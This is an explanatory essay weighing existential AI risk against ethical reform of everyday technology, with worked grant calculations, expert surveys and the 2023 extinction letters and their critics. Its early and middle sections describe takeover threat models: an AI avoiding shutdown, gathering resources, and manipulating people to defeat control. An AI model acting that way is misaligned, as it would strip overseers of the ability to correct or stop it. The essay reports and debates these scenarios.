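# Existential AI Risk and the Ethical Reform of Everyday Technology: Which Is More Urgent, and Does One Crowd Out the Other?

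## Two agendas and the question between them

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI could cause human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Everyday technology reform is gradual change to products people already use, through design standards, law, litigation or consumer pressure. Each cause has its own researchers, campaigners and political allies. The two groups have disagreed for years about which concern deserves attention first, and the dispute became much more public in 2023, after two open letters on the dangers of advanced AI. Some people on each side also believe that the other side's work hinders their own.

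### The existential-risk agenda

People on this side worry about loss of control and about catastrophic misuse, in which someone deliberately uses AI to do enormous damage. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) mentions bioterrorism, cyberterrorism and autonomous warfare among the cases that researchers discuss.

Loss of control is a stranger idea, in which an AI system pursues aims its makers never intended and nobody can stop or correct it. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024), a mathematician who places himself mostly on the safety side, argues that it is possible to build a machine vastly better than people at the mental skills that matter for taking over the world. Evolution produced human intelligence by a crude search, he reasons, and is unlikely to have reached the maximum. Developers could build such a machine in the not-too-distant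 future. Unless they succeed at alignment, which means making a system pursue what its developers and users intend, the machine may end up with goals that conflict with human welfare. Almost any goal would give it a reason to avoid being switched off and to gather resources, because both would help it achieve that goal.

Critics have disputed each step. Some reply that a sufficiently intelligent system would work out that killing people is wrong. Häggström answers that this confuses knowing facts with sharing values, though he concedes that the theory about machine goals is not a mathematical proof. The timing is even harder to determine, and much of the dispute about urgency depends on it.

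The remedies include research on alignment, tests for dangerous capabilities, limits on how far or how fast companies may develop AI, and international agreement, so that restraint in one country does not move the work to another. The bluntest demand came in a statement published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies. It called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people, until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and controllably and the public strongly supported building it. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, reported more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates. The statement does not specify who would judge whether either condition had been met.

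### The everyday-reform agenda

Ethical reform of everyday technology addresses harm that is already happening. Automated systems make biased decisions about people, companies collect data without real consent, apps keep children scrolling, and fraudsters use cloned voices and faces. Some of this harm, such as fake countdown timers on booking sites, doesn't require AI. The remedies are safer design, privacy and fairness standards, liability for firms whose products hurt people, special protection for children, and choices that consumers can use in practice.

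A bill now before the European Union's lawmakers illustrates the scale at which reformers work. On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act to replace the Union's 2005 rules on unfair commercial practices. The Legal 500's *Dark Patterns, Free Trials And Cancel Buttons* (2026) reports that the bill's rule on addictive design would require traders to let adults switch off autoplay, notifications unrelated to their activity, rewards for visiting more often or at set times, and features that simulate a personal relationship, which seems to include companion chatbots. Traders could not offer these features to minors at all.

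Many reformers want addictive features to be off by default. The Social Democratic group in the European Parliament wants to require a user's express agreement before they are turned on, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, welcomes a good part of the proposal but likewise objects that it leaves too much work to users. She also reports the Commission's estimate that it would prevent €13.7 billion of consumer harm each year, including the value of lost time. Requiring these features to be off by default is a small demand compared with a ban on superintelligence, and a legislator could add it to this bill as an amendment.

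### Rough labels

Researchers tend to call the field behind the first agenda "AI safety" and much of the field behind the second "AI ethics". Both began to take formal shape in the mid-2010s, according to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026). AI safety drew on philosophical writing about existential risk. AI ethics grew out of older research on the social effects of algorithms, and it grew faster once deployed systems began to do visible damage.

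Neither name fits well. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) point out that concern for people in the distant future is itself an ethical position, and that biased policing software is surely a safety matter for the people it affects. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would go further and define "AI safety" as all research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, including work on bias and privacy. They favor this definition because a field's boundaries influence who works together and which experts politicians listen to. Both agendas would then share a name, but a funder with one grant to award would still have to choose between them.

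"Near-term" and "long-term" are worse, because both terms assume when the harms will occur. In 2020 the most ambitious study of the question put the median date for transformative AI about three decades away; by 2024, as Häggström notes, many estimates had fallen to less than ten years. Those estimates may prove wrong, but "long-term" is a poor name for something that the people who fear it expect so soon. "Near-term" is a poor name for bias and inequality, which will be around for the foreseeable future. Bristow and colleagues add that the terms also imply a judgement, since "near-term" can make people sound short-sighted, while "long-term" flatters people who apply it to themselves.

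Many people hold both concerns. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the pioneers of modern AI, has said that he considers machines displacing humans a more serious threat than discrimination, but that discrimination also needs urgent action. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) sorted 6,442 conference papers by their safety and ethics keywords. Only 9.5% of the papers mixed the two vocabularies, yet 51% of the authors with at least two papers had used both across their work. Keywords are a crude measure of what people care about, and the same study found that most collaboration stays within one camp, but the 51% figure is still some evidence that the two camps are not completely separate.

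Some people belong to neither camp. Accelerationists want AI development to go faster and regard both agendas as obstacles. Computer-security specialists, open-source developers and critics of corporate power agree with one camp on some points and with the other on the rest.

### The distraction claim, in both directions

Displacement occurs when one concern takes attention, money, staff or lawmaking time that another would otherwise have received. The distraction claim is that displacement happens and does harm.

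The more familiar claim is that extinction warnings draw talent and funding away from work on everyday harms. On this view, because both are finite, whatever goes to speculative catastrophes is lost to people whom technology is hurting now, many of them from groups that already have little power. Roytburg and Miller call the result "deferred justice," meaning that fairness has to wait until somebody has dealt with the hypothetical danger. A harsher version of the argument is that companies talk about extinction out of self-interest, because it makes their products sound powerful and lets executives call for rules on future machines while questions about copyright and surveillance go unanswered. That may well be true of some companies, but a firm can also profit from talking about a real danger, so its self-interest doesn't make the danger any smaller.

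The opposite claim is that everyday reform distracts from the larger danger. Bristow and colleagues write that, to someone who expects uncontrollable AI, working only on algorithmic harms may look like rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic. People make this claim in public much less often than the reverse. Häggström expected the two camps to accuse each other about equally, but found that calls for the other side to step back came overwhelmingly from AI ethics. The safety researchers he talks to rarely object to what ethicists work on, but they do object to being told to keep quiet.

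Häggström is not a neutral observer, but a count of research papers is consistent with his account. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) examined 3,555 papers from the two fields. They classed 1.48% of the ethics papers and 0.34% of the safety papers as "radical confrontation", their term for direct efforts to discredit the other side. The largest category, with 95.4% of all papers, was disengagement, meaning that the papers hardly dealt with the other field's positions. A language model sorted the papers first, and the researchers then checked by hand every paper it had placed outside that category. The study excludes social media and online forums, where much of the quarrelling takes place.

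None of this measures displacement itself, because a campaign can lose money or attention to a rival without anyone objecting, and people can complain about losses that never happened.

### Three questions that people run together

The debate involves three separate questions: which problem is larger, which is more urgent, and whether work on one reduces work on the other. People who argue about distraction often treat an answer to the first as an answer to all three.

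Size is the total harm a problem could do, and urgency is how much is lost by acting later instead of now. A small problem can be very urgent. A subscription trap does far less harm than human extinction would, but the rules that the Digital Fairness Act would replace date from 2005, so a campaigner who misses this bill might wait another twenty years for the next one. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, accordingly told policymakers in its position paper *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* to "urgently update" the law. Conversely, an enormous danger is not urgent if nothing done this year would make any difference to it, which is why people who fear extinction put so much effort into arguing that early action would help.

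Bristow and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement about size and urgency to different estimates of how likely AI agents are to escape human control. The safety camp generally expects that continued progress will eventually produce agents nobody can control, while the ethics camp tends to think the chance is negligible for the foreseeable future. People who agree on every forecast could still rank the problems differently because their values differ. Some want to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, while others give priority to those who carry the heaviest burdens today.

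The third question differs from the first two because answering it requires evidence from budgets, staffing, news coverage and parliamentary calendars. Even if extinction is both the larger and the more urgent problem, child-safety campaigns that draw on different donors and skills might take nothing from the effort to prevent it. If the AI ethicist Meredith Whittaker is right to call existential risk a "ghost story", money spent on it is wasted, but that money might not otherwise have gone to work on biased algorithms. A critic who claims that either concern distracts from the other has to show that it took resources or attention from the other, and that these would have done more good where they were.

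### Substitutes and complements

Economists call two goods substitutes if having more of one leads people to want less of the other, as with butter and margarine. They call them complements if having more of one makes the other more useful, as with printers and ink.

Suppose a regulator has ten engineers. An hour that one of them spends checking whether a chatbot encourages self-harm can't be spent checking whether the most advanced models could help someone make a weapon, so within this year's budget the two jobs are substitutes. But if a scandal over the chatbot persuades parliament to give the regulator a legal right to inspect AI models and the money for ten more engineers, both kinds of testing can grow, and each can use powers and skills that the other helped to create. The jobs are then complements, although the work itself hasn't changed.

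Häggström puts the same thought in general form, with AI safety as A, AI ethics as B, and the two together as C. If the attention available to C is fixed, every gain for A is a loss for B. If publicity for A makes people take the whole subject more seriously, C grows, and some of the growth may go to B. In an invented example, A starts with 20 units of attention and B with 80, and A then rises to 40. B drops to 60 if C stays at 100, but rises to 90 if C grows to 130. B gains whenever C grows by more than A does. Häggström thought the evidence available in 2024 was too thin to say which case describes the real world.

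The two agendas can also help each other or compete in their technical work. Safety and ethics researchers both need to understand how opaque models reach their outputs, so a better method for one group can help the other. But Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also cite a proof that building a model that both resists manipulation and protects private data is harder than achieving either alone. A developer with a fixed budget may have to give up some of one protection to get more of the other, even if the two research communities get along.

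## How each side decides what is urgent

A funder with one grant to award needs a way to compare a campaign for safer children's apps with research on controlling future AI. The usual tool is expected value, which is the worth of an outcome multiplied by the probability of bringing it about. A one-in-ten chance of saving 500 lives counts for as much as saving 50 lives for certain. The main philosophical arguments for putting extinction risk first use this reasoning. Some reformers distrust it when the probability is tiny and the stakes are enormous.

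### The case for putting extinction first

The philosopher Bostrom published an influential version of the argument in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). If Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time, there is room for 10¹⁶ human lives. Lowering the probability of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives in expectation. Bostrom considers this estimate conservative because it leaves out space settlement and minds that run on computers. He concludes that anyone acting out of impersonal concern for humanity should mostly try to reduce the risk of existential catastrophe, though he offers this as a rule of thumb and accepts that there are other moral aims.

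Much of the argument for prioritizing existential risk depends on permanence. Bostrom borrows a comparison from another philosopher, Derek Parfit, between peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. Parfit believed that most people see the larger gap between the first two, but he saw a far larger one between the last two, because survivors could continue a history that may have barely begun. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) quotes Toby Ord's description of an existential catastrophe as "the decisive moment of human history". Societies usually learn that a product is dangerous when it hurts people, and then change the rules, which nobody could do after extinction.

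Neglect strengthens the case because, if few people work on a problem, the cheapest and most useful projects are probably still undone, so the next grant can do a lot of good. Bostrom thought that funding basic analysis of existential risks might be the most cost-effective option of all, because so little of it existed. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, cites an estimate by Hilary Greaves and Will MacAskill that early efforts to detect dangerous asteroids had an expected cost of fourteen cents per life saved.

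In *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk*, Beckstead argues that reducing existential risk is probably the most urgent global priority. He bases this claim on four ethical judgements: it matters that people exist in the future, additional periods of flourishing do not diminish in value, future benefits should not be discounted, and people should maximize expected value even in one-off gambles with low odds and high stakes. These judgements concern how much is at stake, not whether the work could wait ten years.

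The existential-risk side's case for urgency depends on there being limited time to act. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has said that climate change left decades to respond and that AI may not, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. If developers build a system that can resist correction before anyone knows how to align it, research that arrives a year later will be too late to help.

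### The case for present harms

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, accept that AI might one day go rogue, but argue that a global priority should be urgent as well as important, and that other risks from AI are as important and much more urgent. Systems already in use cause concentrated harm, which people can reduce without waiting for an unpredictable scientific advance. They also ask why anyone should trust society to manage future AI if it won't do the hard work of managing the AI it has. Their argument rested partly on the belief that most people who warned of extinction thought runaway AI was still some way off, which was a fair reading in May 2023 but is a weaker premise now.

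Reformers have the better evidence. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, points to rigorous studies of existing harms and to remedies already proposed, such as those against the use of facial recognition to track individuals. Investigators can find and count the victims. But good evidence of harm doesn't show that a remedy works. A researcher can show that an app keeps teenagers awake without knowing whether letting them turn off autoplay would help them sleep.

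Richards and colleagues also think society can safely wait and see, because AI systems depend on people for electricity, chips and networks. A machine could not do without humanity until the whole economy ran itself, and each step towards that would give people a chance to intervene. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the opposing view, in which an AI able to improve itself quickly becomes far more capable than people and defeats every attempt to regain control, partly by manipulating them. Richards and colleagues answer that the obvious defense against manipulation is to work on the scams and fabrications of today's AI. That seems right, but it doesn't settle whether waiting is safe. Waiting for the first visible warning makes sense only for someone who expects a long series of them rather than a sudden jump.

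Some reformers would object to the whole comparison, because expected value counts a year of life the same whoever gains it. Thorstad mentions philosophers who hold that present duties, such as the duty to repair a wrong, take precedence over improving the far future. If a woman misses out on a job because of a company's biased hiring software, the company owes her something, and it can't meet that obligation by helping a larger number of strangers in 2100. This is a strong argument about what companies and courts should do, but it applies less clearly to a charity that has wronged nobody and is only deciding where to give.

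Another objection is that the extinction argument multiplies tiny probabilities by vast stakes. Richards and colleagues compare it to Pascal's wager, the claim that one should believe in God because the penalty for being wrong is infinite. Any nonzero probability of an infinite loss outweighs everything else, so the argument would justify almost anything. Bostrom's losses are finite, which weakens the objection as they state it. It still has some force, because a number like 10¹⁶ can outweigh any ordinary good almost as easily as infinity can.

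Bostrom partly answers this by arguing that a risk isn't negligible just because nobody can quantify it, and that when an analyst calculates that a disaster is extremely unlikely, the chance of a mistake in the analysis may be larger than the calculated probability. He compares facing such a risk to standing outside a cave that may contain a hungry lion. The asteroid example also shows why a small probability isn't enough to decide how much to spend on a danger. Richards and colleagues cite asteroid strikes as a danger to which society sensibly devotes few resources, while Greaves and MacAskill estimate that the early detection work was a bargain. Both can be right, because the first money spent on a neglected danger may do a lot of good even if the danger should never become a top priority.

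### One grant, worked through

Suppose, for illustration, that a grant to everyday reform saves 1,000 life-years, perhaps by preventing the deaths of 25 young people who each live another 40 years. Human extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of 8.2 billion people, or 328 billion life-years in total. An equal grant to risk reduction would save as many life-years in expectation if it lowered the probability of extinction by about 3 in a billion (1,000 divided by 328 billion).

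That target may be easy to meet. If 10,000 grants of this size together lowered the risk by one percentage point, each would lower it by one in a million on average, and the risk grant would do more than 300 times as much good as the reform grant. If the same reduction took ten million grants, each would lower the risk by one in a billion on average, and the reform grant would do about three times as much good as the risk grant.

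Nobody can measure which of these is nearer the truth, because there are no past AI extinctions from which to work out a rate, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the grant. Some grants might even raise the risk, for instance by helping a developer build a more powerful system sooner. The reform figure is also an estimate, and life-years are a poor unit for discrimination or lost privacy. But researchers can check the effects of a reform and correct a bad estimate.

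The example also separates the probability of extinction from the amount one contribution can change it, which critics often merge. Someone may think extinction quite likely, say 10%, and still believe that one grant can change that figure only by billionths. Critics are therefore wrong about many advocates when they say the whole case depends on a tiny chance of disaster. A single donor or campaigner can expect to make only a tiny difference, but the same is true of a single voter in a national election.

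### What a year's delay costs

The calculations so far leave out what is lost by waiting. Suppose that if the grant comes a year late, reform loses all of its 1,000 life-years, because the people it would have saved have died. Suppose also that the risk work has a 20% chance of becoming impossible by next year, but would otherwise be just as useful then.

Nobody can measure how much the risk grant lowers the probability of extinction, but whether it should go before reform depends on that number. If the grant lowers the probability by one in a billion, it is worth 328 life-years, and delaying it loses a fifth of that, or about 66, so reform should go first. If it lowers the probability by one in a million, delaying it loses about 65,600 life-years, and the risk work should go first by a wide margin.

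If the AI-risk grant reduces the risk by between about 3 and 15 in a billion, it is worth more than the reform grant but is less urgent. A reduction of 10 in a billion, for example, is worth 3,280 life-years, over three times as much as the reform grant, and delaying that grant by a year loses only 656 of them. A funder who can afford one grant this year and the other next year should therefore start with reform, for an expected total of 3,624 life-years instead of 3,280.

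The assumption that reform loses all its benefit if delayed favors reform. A law that would protect children for twenty years loses roughly a twentieth of its benefit if it passes a year late. It loses much more if the next chance to legislate is many years away, as may be the case with the Digital Fairness Act.

### How soon the window might close

The 20% in the example is a guess about timing, and forecasts of AI progress can at least show whether it is plausible. The largest recent survey comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has questioned AI researchers since 2016. It published its fourth round in September 2026 but did the fieldwork in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts invited researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% of them replied, and 1,580 remained after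 the group removed people invited by mistake.

The survey asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. In 2016, respondents gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2061. That date moved to 2059 in the 2022 survey, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest round. When respondents were asked about the automation of every occupation, the date was 2098. The two questions sound nearly alike, and the researchers can't fully explain the 56-year gap between the answers.

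To see how these dates affect the loss from delay, suppose that risk work becomes impossible once such machines exist, and that their chance of arriving is the same each year and adds up to 50% by the forecast date. Counting from 2026, the example then gives these results, which are again only illustrative.

| Year with a 50% chance of arrival | Chance that a year's delay is too late | Cost of waiting if the grant cuts risk by 1 in a billion | Cost of waiting if it cuts risk by 1 in a million | Cut at which waiting costs as much as it does for reform |
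|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 2029 | 20% | 66 life-years | 65,600 life-years | 15 in a billion |
| 2042 | 4% | 14 life-years | 13,900 life-years | 72 in a billion |
| 2098 | 1% | 3 life-years | 3,100 life-years | 320 in a billion |

The original 20% thus corresponds to a very short timeline. Moving the timeline from 2029 to 2098 reduces the loss from waiting about twentyfold, but the two guesses about the grant's effect differ by a factor of a thousand. The timeline alone therefore decides the order of the grants only if the guess about the effect falls in the middle of that range.

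Short timelines also create a problem for the existential-risk side that the table leaves out. They make delay more harmful, but they also rule out some projects that would otherwise be worth funding. A treaty that takes ten years to negotiate is no use against a danger three years away. Longer timelines leave time for slow projects, although some of the technical research may concern systems that nobody uses by then.

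More recent forecasts vary widely. In early October 2026, Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers about artificial general intelligence, which it defined as a system able to do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, 22.3% believed that it already existed and another 24.3% expected it within two years, but 52.4% thought that reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough. The sample is small and the definition is less demanding than the one AI Impacts used, so these answers don't show that the 2042 date has moved. Portfolio reports that the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a recurring survey, expects considerably less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do.

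### How likely the experts think it is

The AI Impacts survey also asked how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%. The middle half of the answers ran from 1% to 25%. Hanania points this out in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* and takes it as a sign that the field can't agree on anything. He has a point, since people rarely call a range that wide expert knowledge. Still, even a 1% chance of such an outcome is high for someone deciding whether to take the danger seriously.

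Prominent individuals disagree at least as much. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the forecasting group AI Futures, gives an estimate of about 80%, and that Yann LeCun, who won the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, does not have the same worry. Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate". He also said that nobody knows how to estimate it.

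The same percentage can refer to different outcomes. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports another 10% estimate, from more than 270 experts consulted by the MIT AI Risk Initiative. This one is for the chance, within five years and without further safeguards, of more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. A severe cyberattack could cause losses on that scale without destroying humanity's future.

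Researchers who see a real chance of extinction don't necessarily worry about it most. In the AI Impacts survey, 83% were substantially or extremely concerned about the spread of false information, such as deepfakes, over the next thirty years, while only 46% were as concerned about powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio also mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer freely. Respondents may have ranked their worries by probability or by what they could do something about. Either would be sensible, but neither is the same as ranking by expected loss, so the surveys support the existential-risk side on probability and give reformers some support on priorities.

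### What future generations add

The worked example counted only people alive today. On Bostrom's conservative assumptions, the future holds about 10¹⁸ life-years, about three million times as many. Counting them lowers the break-even point for the risk grant from 3 in a billion to one in a million billion. Even if the reduction in risk were one in a billion, a year's delay would lose 200 million life-years. If those numbers are right, almost any competent work on preventing extinction beats almost any reform.

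Thorstad thinks these estimates are badly inflated, even if he accepts, for the sake of argument, that future lives count fully. His first objection is that extinction is a repeated risk. Humanity has to survive ten million centuries in a row to reach the billion-year future that Bostrom values. If the risk in each century is *r*, the chance of surviving *N* centuries is (1 − *r*)^*N*. For even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting the full billion years, the risk per century has to fall below about two in a million. Many people who want to reduce existential risk put it at 15 to 20% for this century alone. Bostrom's modest-looking reduction therefore requires a world about 100,000 times safer than the one they describe, and later generations, whom nobody alive today controls, would have to keep it that safe.

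A related objection is that people whom an AI safety project saves could still die out from a pandemic or a war, so the project doesn't save the whole of the future. If this background risk is a constant 20% per century, humanity can expect only about four more centuries after it survives this one. In the worked example, with a steady population of 8.2 billion, those centuries add about 3.3 trillion life-years, which is ten times what people alive today stand to lose, rather than three million times. At a risk of 1% per century, the multiple is about 250. Thorstad adds that the population may fall well below one billion, which would shrink the total further.

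The effect on policy can be large. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the cost of saving a life-year by spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of biological catastrophe by 1% of its existing level. With their highest estimates of how often such catastrophes would occur, the cost was between 12.5 cents and $5. When Thorstad added a background risk of 20% per century, it rose to between $50 and $200. When he then assumed that the spending would lower the risk only in this century, it rose to between $250 and $1,000. The best global health programs save a life-year for about $100. The biosecurity figures don't carry over to AI, for which many researchers give much higher probabilities of disaster, but the same correction applies to both.

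His argument is awkward for people who believe the world is very dangerous. The higher they think the total risk is, the less removing one part of it is worth, because something else will probably destroy humanity soon afterwards. They usually reply with the "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that risk is high now but will soon fall to a permanently low level. If that is true, humanity can expect a long future, and much of Bostrom's number is restored. Someone who expects well-aligned AI to help control other dangers has a reason to believe it. But this reply requires a forecast of the next million years as well as the next twenty.

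A simpler reply is to leave future people out of the calculation. Some philosophers give no weight to creating additional happy people, so they would answer no to Beckstead's question about whether it matters that people exist in the future. They can still object to the death of the 8.2 billion people alive today. Thorstad's objections barely reduce that smaller sum, since a background risk of 20% per century removes less than a tenth of the next 40 years. That leaves the original break-even of about 3 in a billion, and the existential-risk side could win or lose at that threshold.

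### Catastrophe by accumulation

All of these sums assign each grant to a separate category, and Kasirzadeh argues that this is a mistake. In the usual picture of existential risk, which she calls decisive, one extremely powerful system causes a sudden catastrophe. She adds accumulative risk, in which many smaller harms from many AI systems weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. People usually classify these smaller harms as ethical or social.

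She illustrates the idea with an imagined world in 2040. Fabricated media have made public argument nearly impossible, criminals break into household devices, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of pre-2025 jobs. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, riots follow, and people no longer trust each other enough to cooperate on repairs. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. No single AI application could have caused the catastrophe, and a healthier society might have recovered from the blackout.

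In the worked example, this would give the reform grant a second source of value. If the grant also lowered the probability of extinction by 3 in a billion, it would be worth about 2,000 life-years instead of 1,000. Delay would also do more damage, because the harms compound while the funder waits. But Kasirzadeh gives no probability for the accumulative path, so her argument adds a second unmeasured number to the comparison. She also leaves locating the critical thresholds to later work.

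Critics can reply that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh answers that the modern world is far more interconnected than any earlier one, and cites how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The example supports her claim that a crisis can spread quickly, but it is weaker evidence that the damage would be permanent, because most of those economies recovered. Critics can also object that nobody could track so many interacting harms. She sees this complexity as a reason to build better monitoring, but agrees that it needs a lot of development.

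She recommends central control of advanced AI to prevent a decisive catastrophe, on the model of nuclear non-proliferation. She also wants regulators in each sector to share what they learn to prevent an accumulative one, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. She acknowledges that not every social harm has existential implications, so reformers can't use this argument to defend their entire agenda. Better security for household devices and power grids clearly fits her scenario, but a rule that makes free trials easier to cancel doesn't, and reformers will have to justify it by the money and trouble it saves people now.

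## The 2023 warnings about extinction and the critics' replies

In March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable language model. Later that month, the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter that more than 31,000 people eventually signed. It asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, in a way outsiders could verify, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs didn't act quickly. During the pause, the labs and independent experts would agree on safety rules, which outside experts would audit.

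Only part of the March 2023 open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" concerned human survival. The signatories also asked whether people should let machines spread propaganda or take over all the jobs. They wanted new regulators, watermarks to identify synthetic media, liability for harm caused by AI, and public money for safety research. A campaigner for everyday reform could have supported most of that list. No leading lab announced a pause in response.

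The first work the letter cited was "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Margaret Mitchell and others on the risks of building ever larger language models. They rejected the letter. Mitchell told Reuters that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

Bender, Gebru, McMillan-Major and Mitchell, who wrote the paper, published a joint reply on 31 March through DAIR (2023), the research institute that Gebru founded. They agreed with the letter's call for watermarks and its view that unelected technology executives shouldn't decide how AI develops. But they objected that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way, which they listed as the exploitation of workers and theft of data, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of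 power in a few companies. They asked for laws that would make companies label synthetic media, disclose their training data and model designs, and answer for what their products produce. They also wanted a say for the people affected, such as artists whose work companies had taken and workers traumatized by filtering the output of these systems.

"None" was too strong, because watermarks and liability would help against synthetic media. The complaint was fair about the artists and the workers, whom the letter doesn't mention. AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* made a similar argument, accepting that misinformation, lost jobs and safety were real risks but disputing how the letter presented them.

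Gebru and her co-authors also argued in their reply that talk of "powerful digital minds" leads people to trust chatbots too much, and to blame the machine for harm when they should blame the company that built it. If they were right, the letter's language could have done damage even without taking money or attention from anyone.

### One sentence in May

The next warning was a single sentence. On 30 May, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that preventing human extinction by AI should be "a global priority", like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The statement proposed no law, agency or budget, so people who disagreed about all three could sign it.

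In the press release, the group added that the harms people already felt also had to be addressed, and its director, Dan Hendrycks, mentioned misinformation and malicious use. But the statement singled out extinction, and that was the part politicians repeated. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, mention a speech to the European Parliament in which Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, echoed the statement.

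Lazar and colleagues replied on the day the statement came out. Besides their argument about urgency, they pointed out that a malicious person using AI could do whatever a rogue AI might do, and much sooner. They also challenged the executives who had signed to shut down their data centers and hand everything over to governments if they thought that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone. This challenge is harder to answer for someone who expects disaster from the next model than for someone who thinks the danger is ten years away, and who could reasonably ask governments to prepare while the work continues. Lazar and colleagues wanted institutions that would reduce today's risks and also be ready for new ones.

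Others took both present and future risks seriously. Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, shared a separate statement on AI harms that Gebru had also signed. Nelson added that her policy working group considered both present harms and uncertain future risks urgent, according to VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement against AI*. Brauner and Chan (2023) wrote in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that the possibility of doomsday was no reason to stop talking about present harms.

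### Nature's editorial and the low bar

In June 2023 the editors of the journal *Nature* told people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday while AI posed risks today. According to Swoboda and colleagues, the editors mainly objected that doomsday talk encourages countries to race for more powerful AI and lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion of risk and regulation. The editors wanted serious discussion of "actual risks" and action to contain them.

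*Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) gives the fullest answer to the editorial. Price is a philosopher who helped found a center for research on existential risk at Cambridge. A first version, *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023), had appeared within weeks of the editorial. Price argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Hospitals accept many false alarms about heart attacks because missing a real one could be fatal. Criminal courts guard against the opposite mistake by putting the burden of proof on the prosecution, because convicting an innocent person is so bad.

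Price illustrates this with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold weather could make the rubber seals in the booster rockets fail, and managers overruled them. NASA's managers aimed for no more than 1 catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the real figure at about 1 in 100. Price suggests borrowing a stricter standard from commercial aviation for a danger to the whole species. With about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, the risk is roughly 1 in 10 million per flight. He offers this as a crude upper limit on the risk people should accept from AI.

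By that standard, anyone who dismisses the danger needs to be at least 99.99999% sure it won't happen. *Nature*'s editors couldn't be that sure, especially when leading AI researchers disagreed with them. Price argues only that the editors had no basis for dismissing the researchers as fearmongers, not that the researchers are right.

But, as with asteroids, taking a danger seriously doesn't settle how much to spend on it. NASA's managers accepted a 1-in-100,000 chance of losing seven people. For eight billion people, the same expected number of deaths would require a chance of about 1 in 100 trillion. Nobody could show that any new technology is that safe, so a regulator who applied this rule literally would have to treat almost every imaginable disaster as a priority. Price sees the problem and relies on experts to say which warnings deserve attention. He also argues that people should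 work on immediate and distant risks together. *Nature*'s editors could therefore accept his principle and still worry that, in practice, the distant risk would get most of the attention.

### Finite attention

The *Nature* editorial mostly asserted that extinction talk was a distraction. In July, Richards and colleagues tried to explain how that distraction would occur. A government can pass only so many laws in a year, researchers can think about only so many risks, and funders have to choose. Attention is also limited, and people take cues from one another about where to direct it, so public debate tends to focus on one subject at a time. On this account, calling extinction a global priority would draw attention away from privacy, biased decisions and the effect of AI on workers, even if everyone who said so also cared about those problems.

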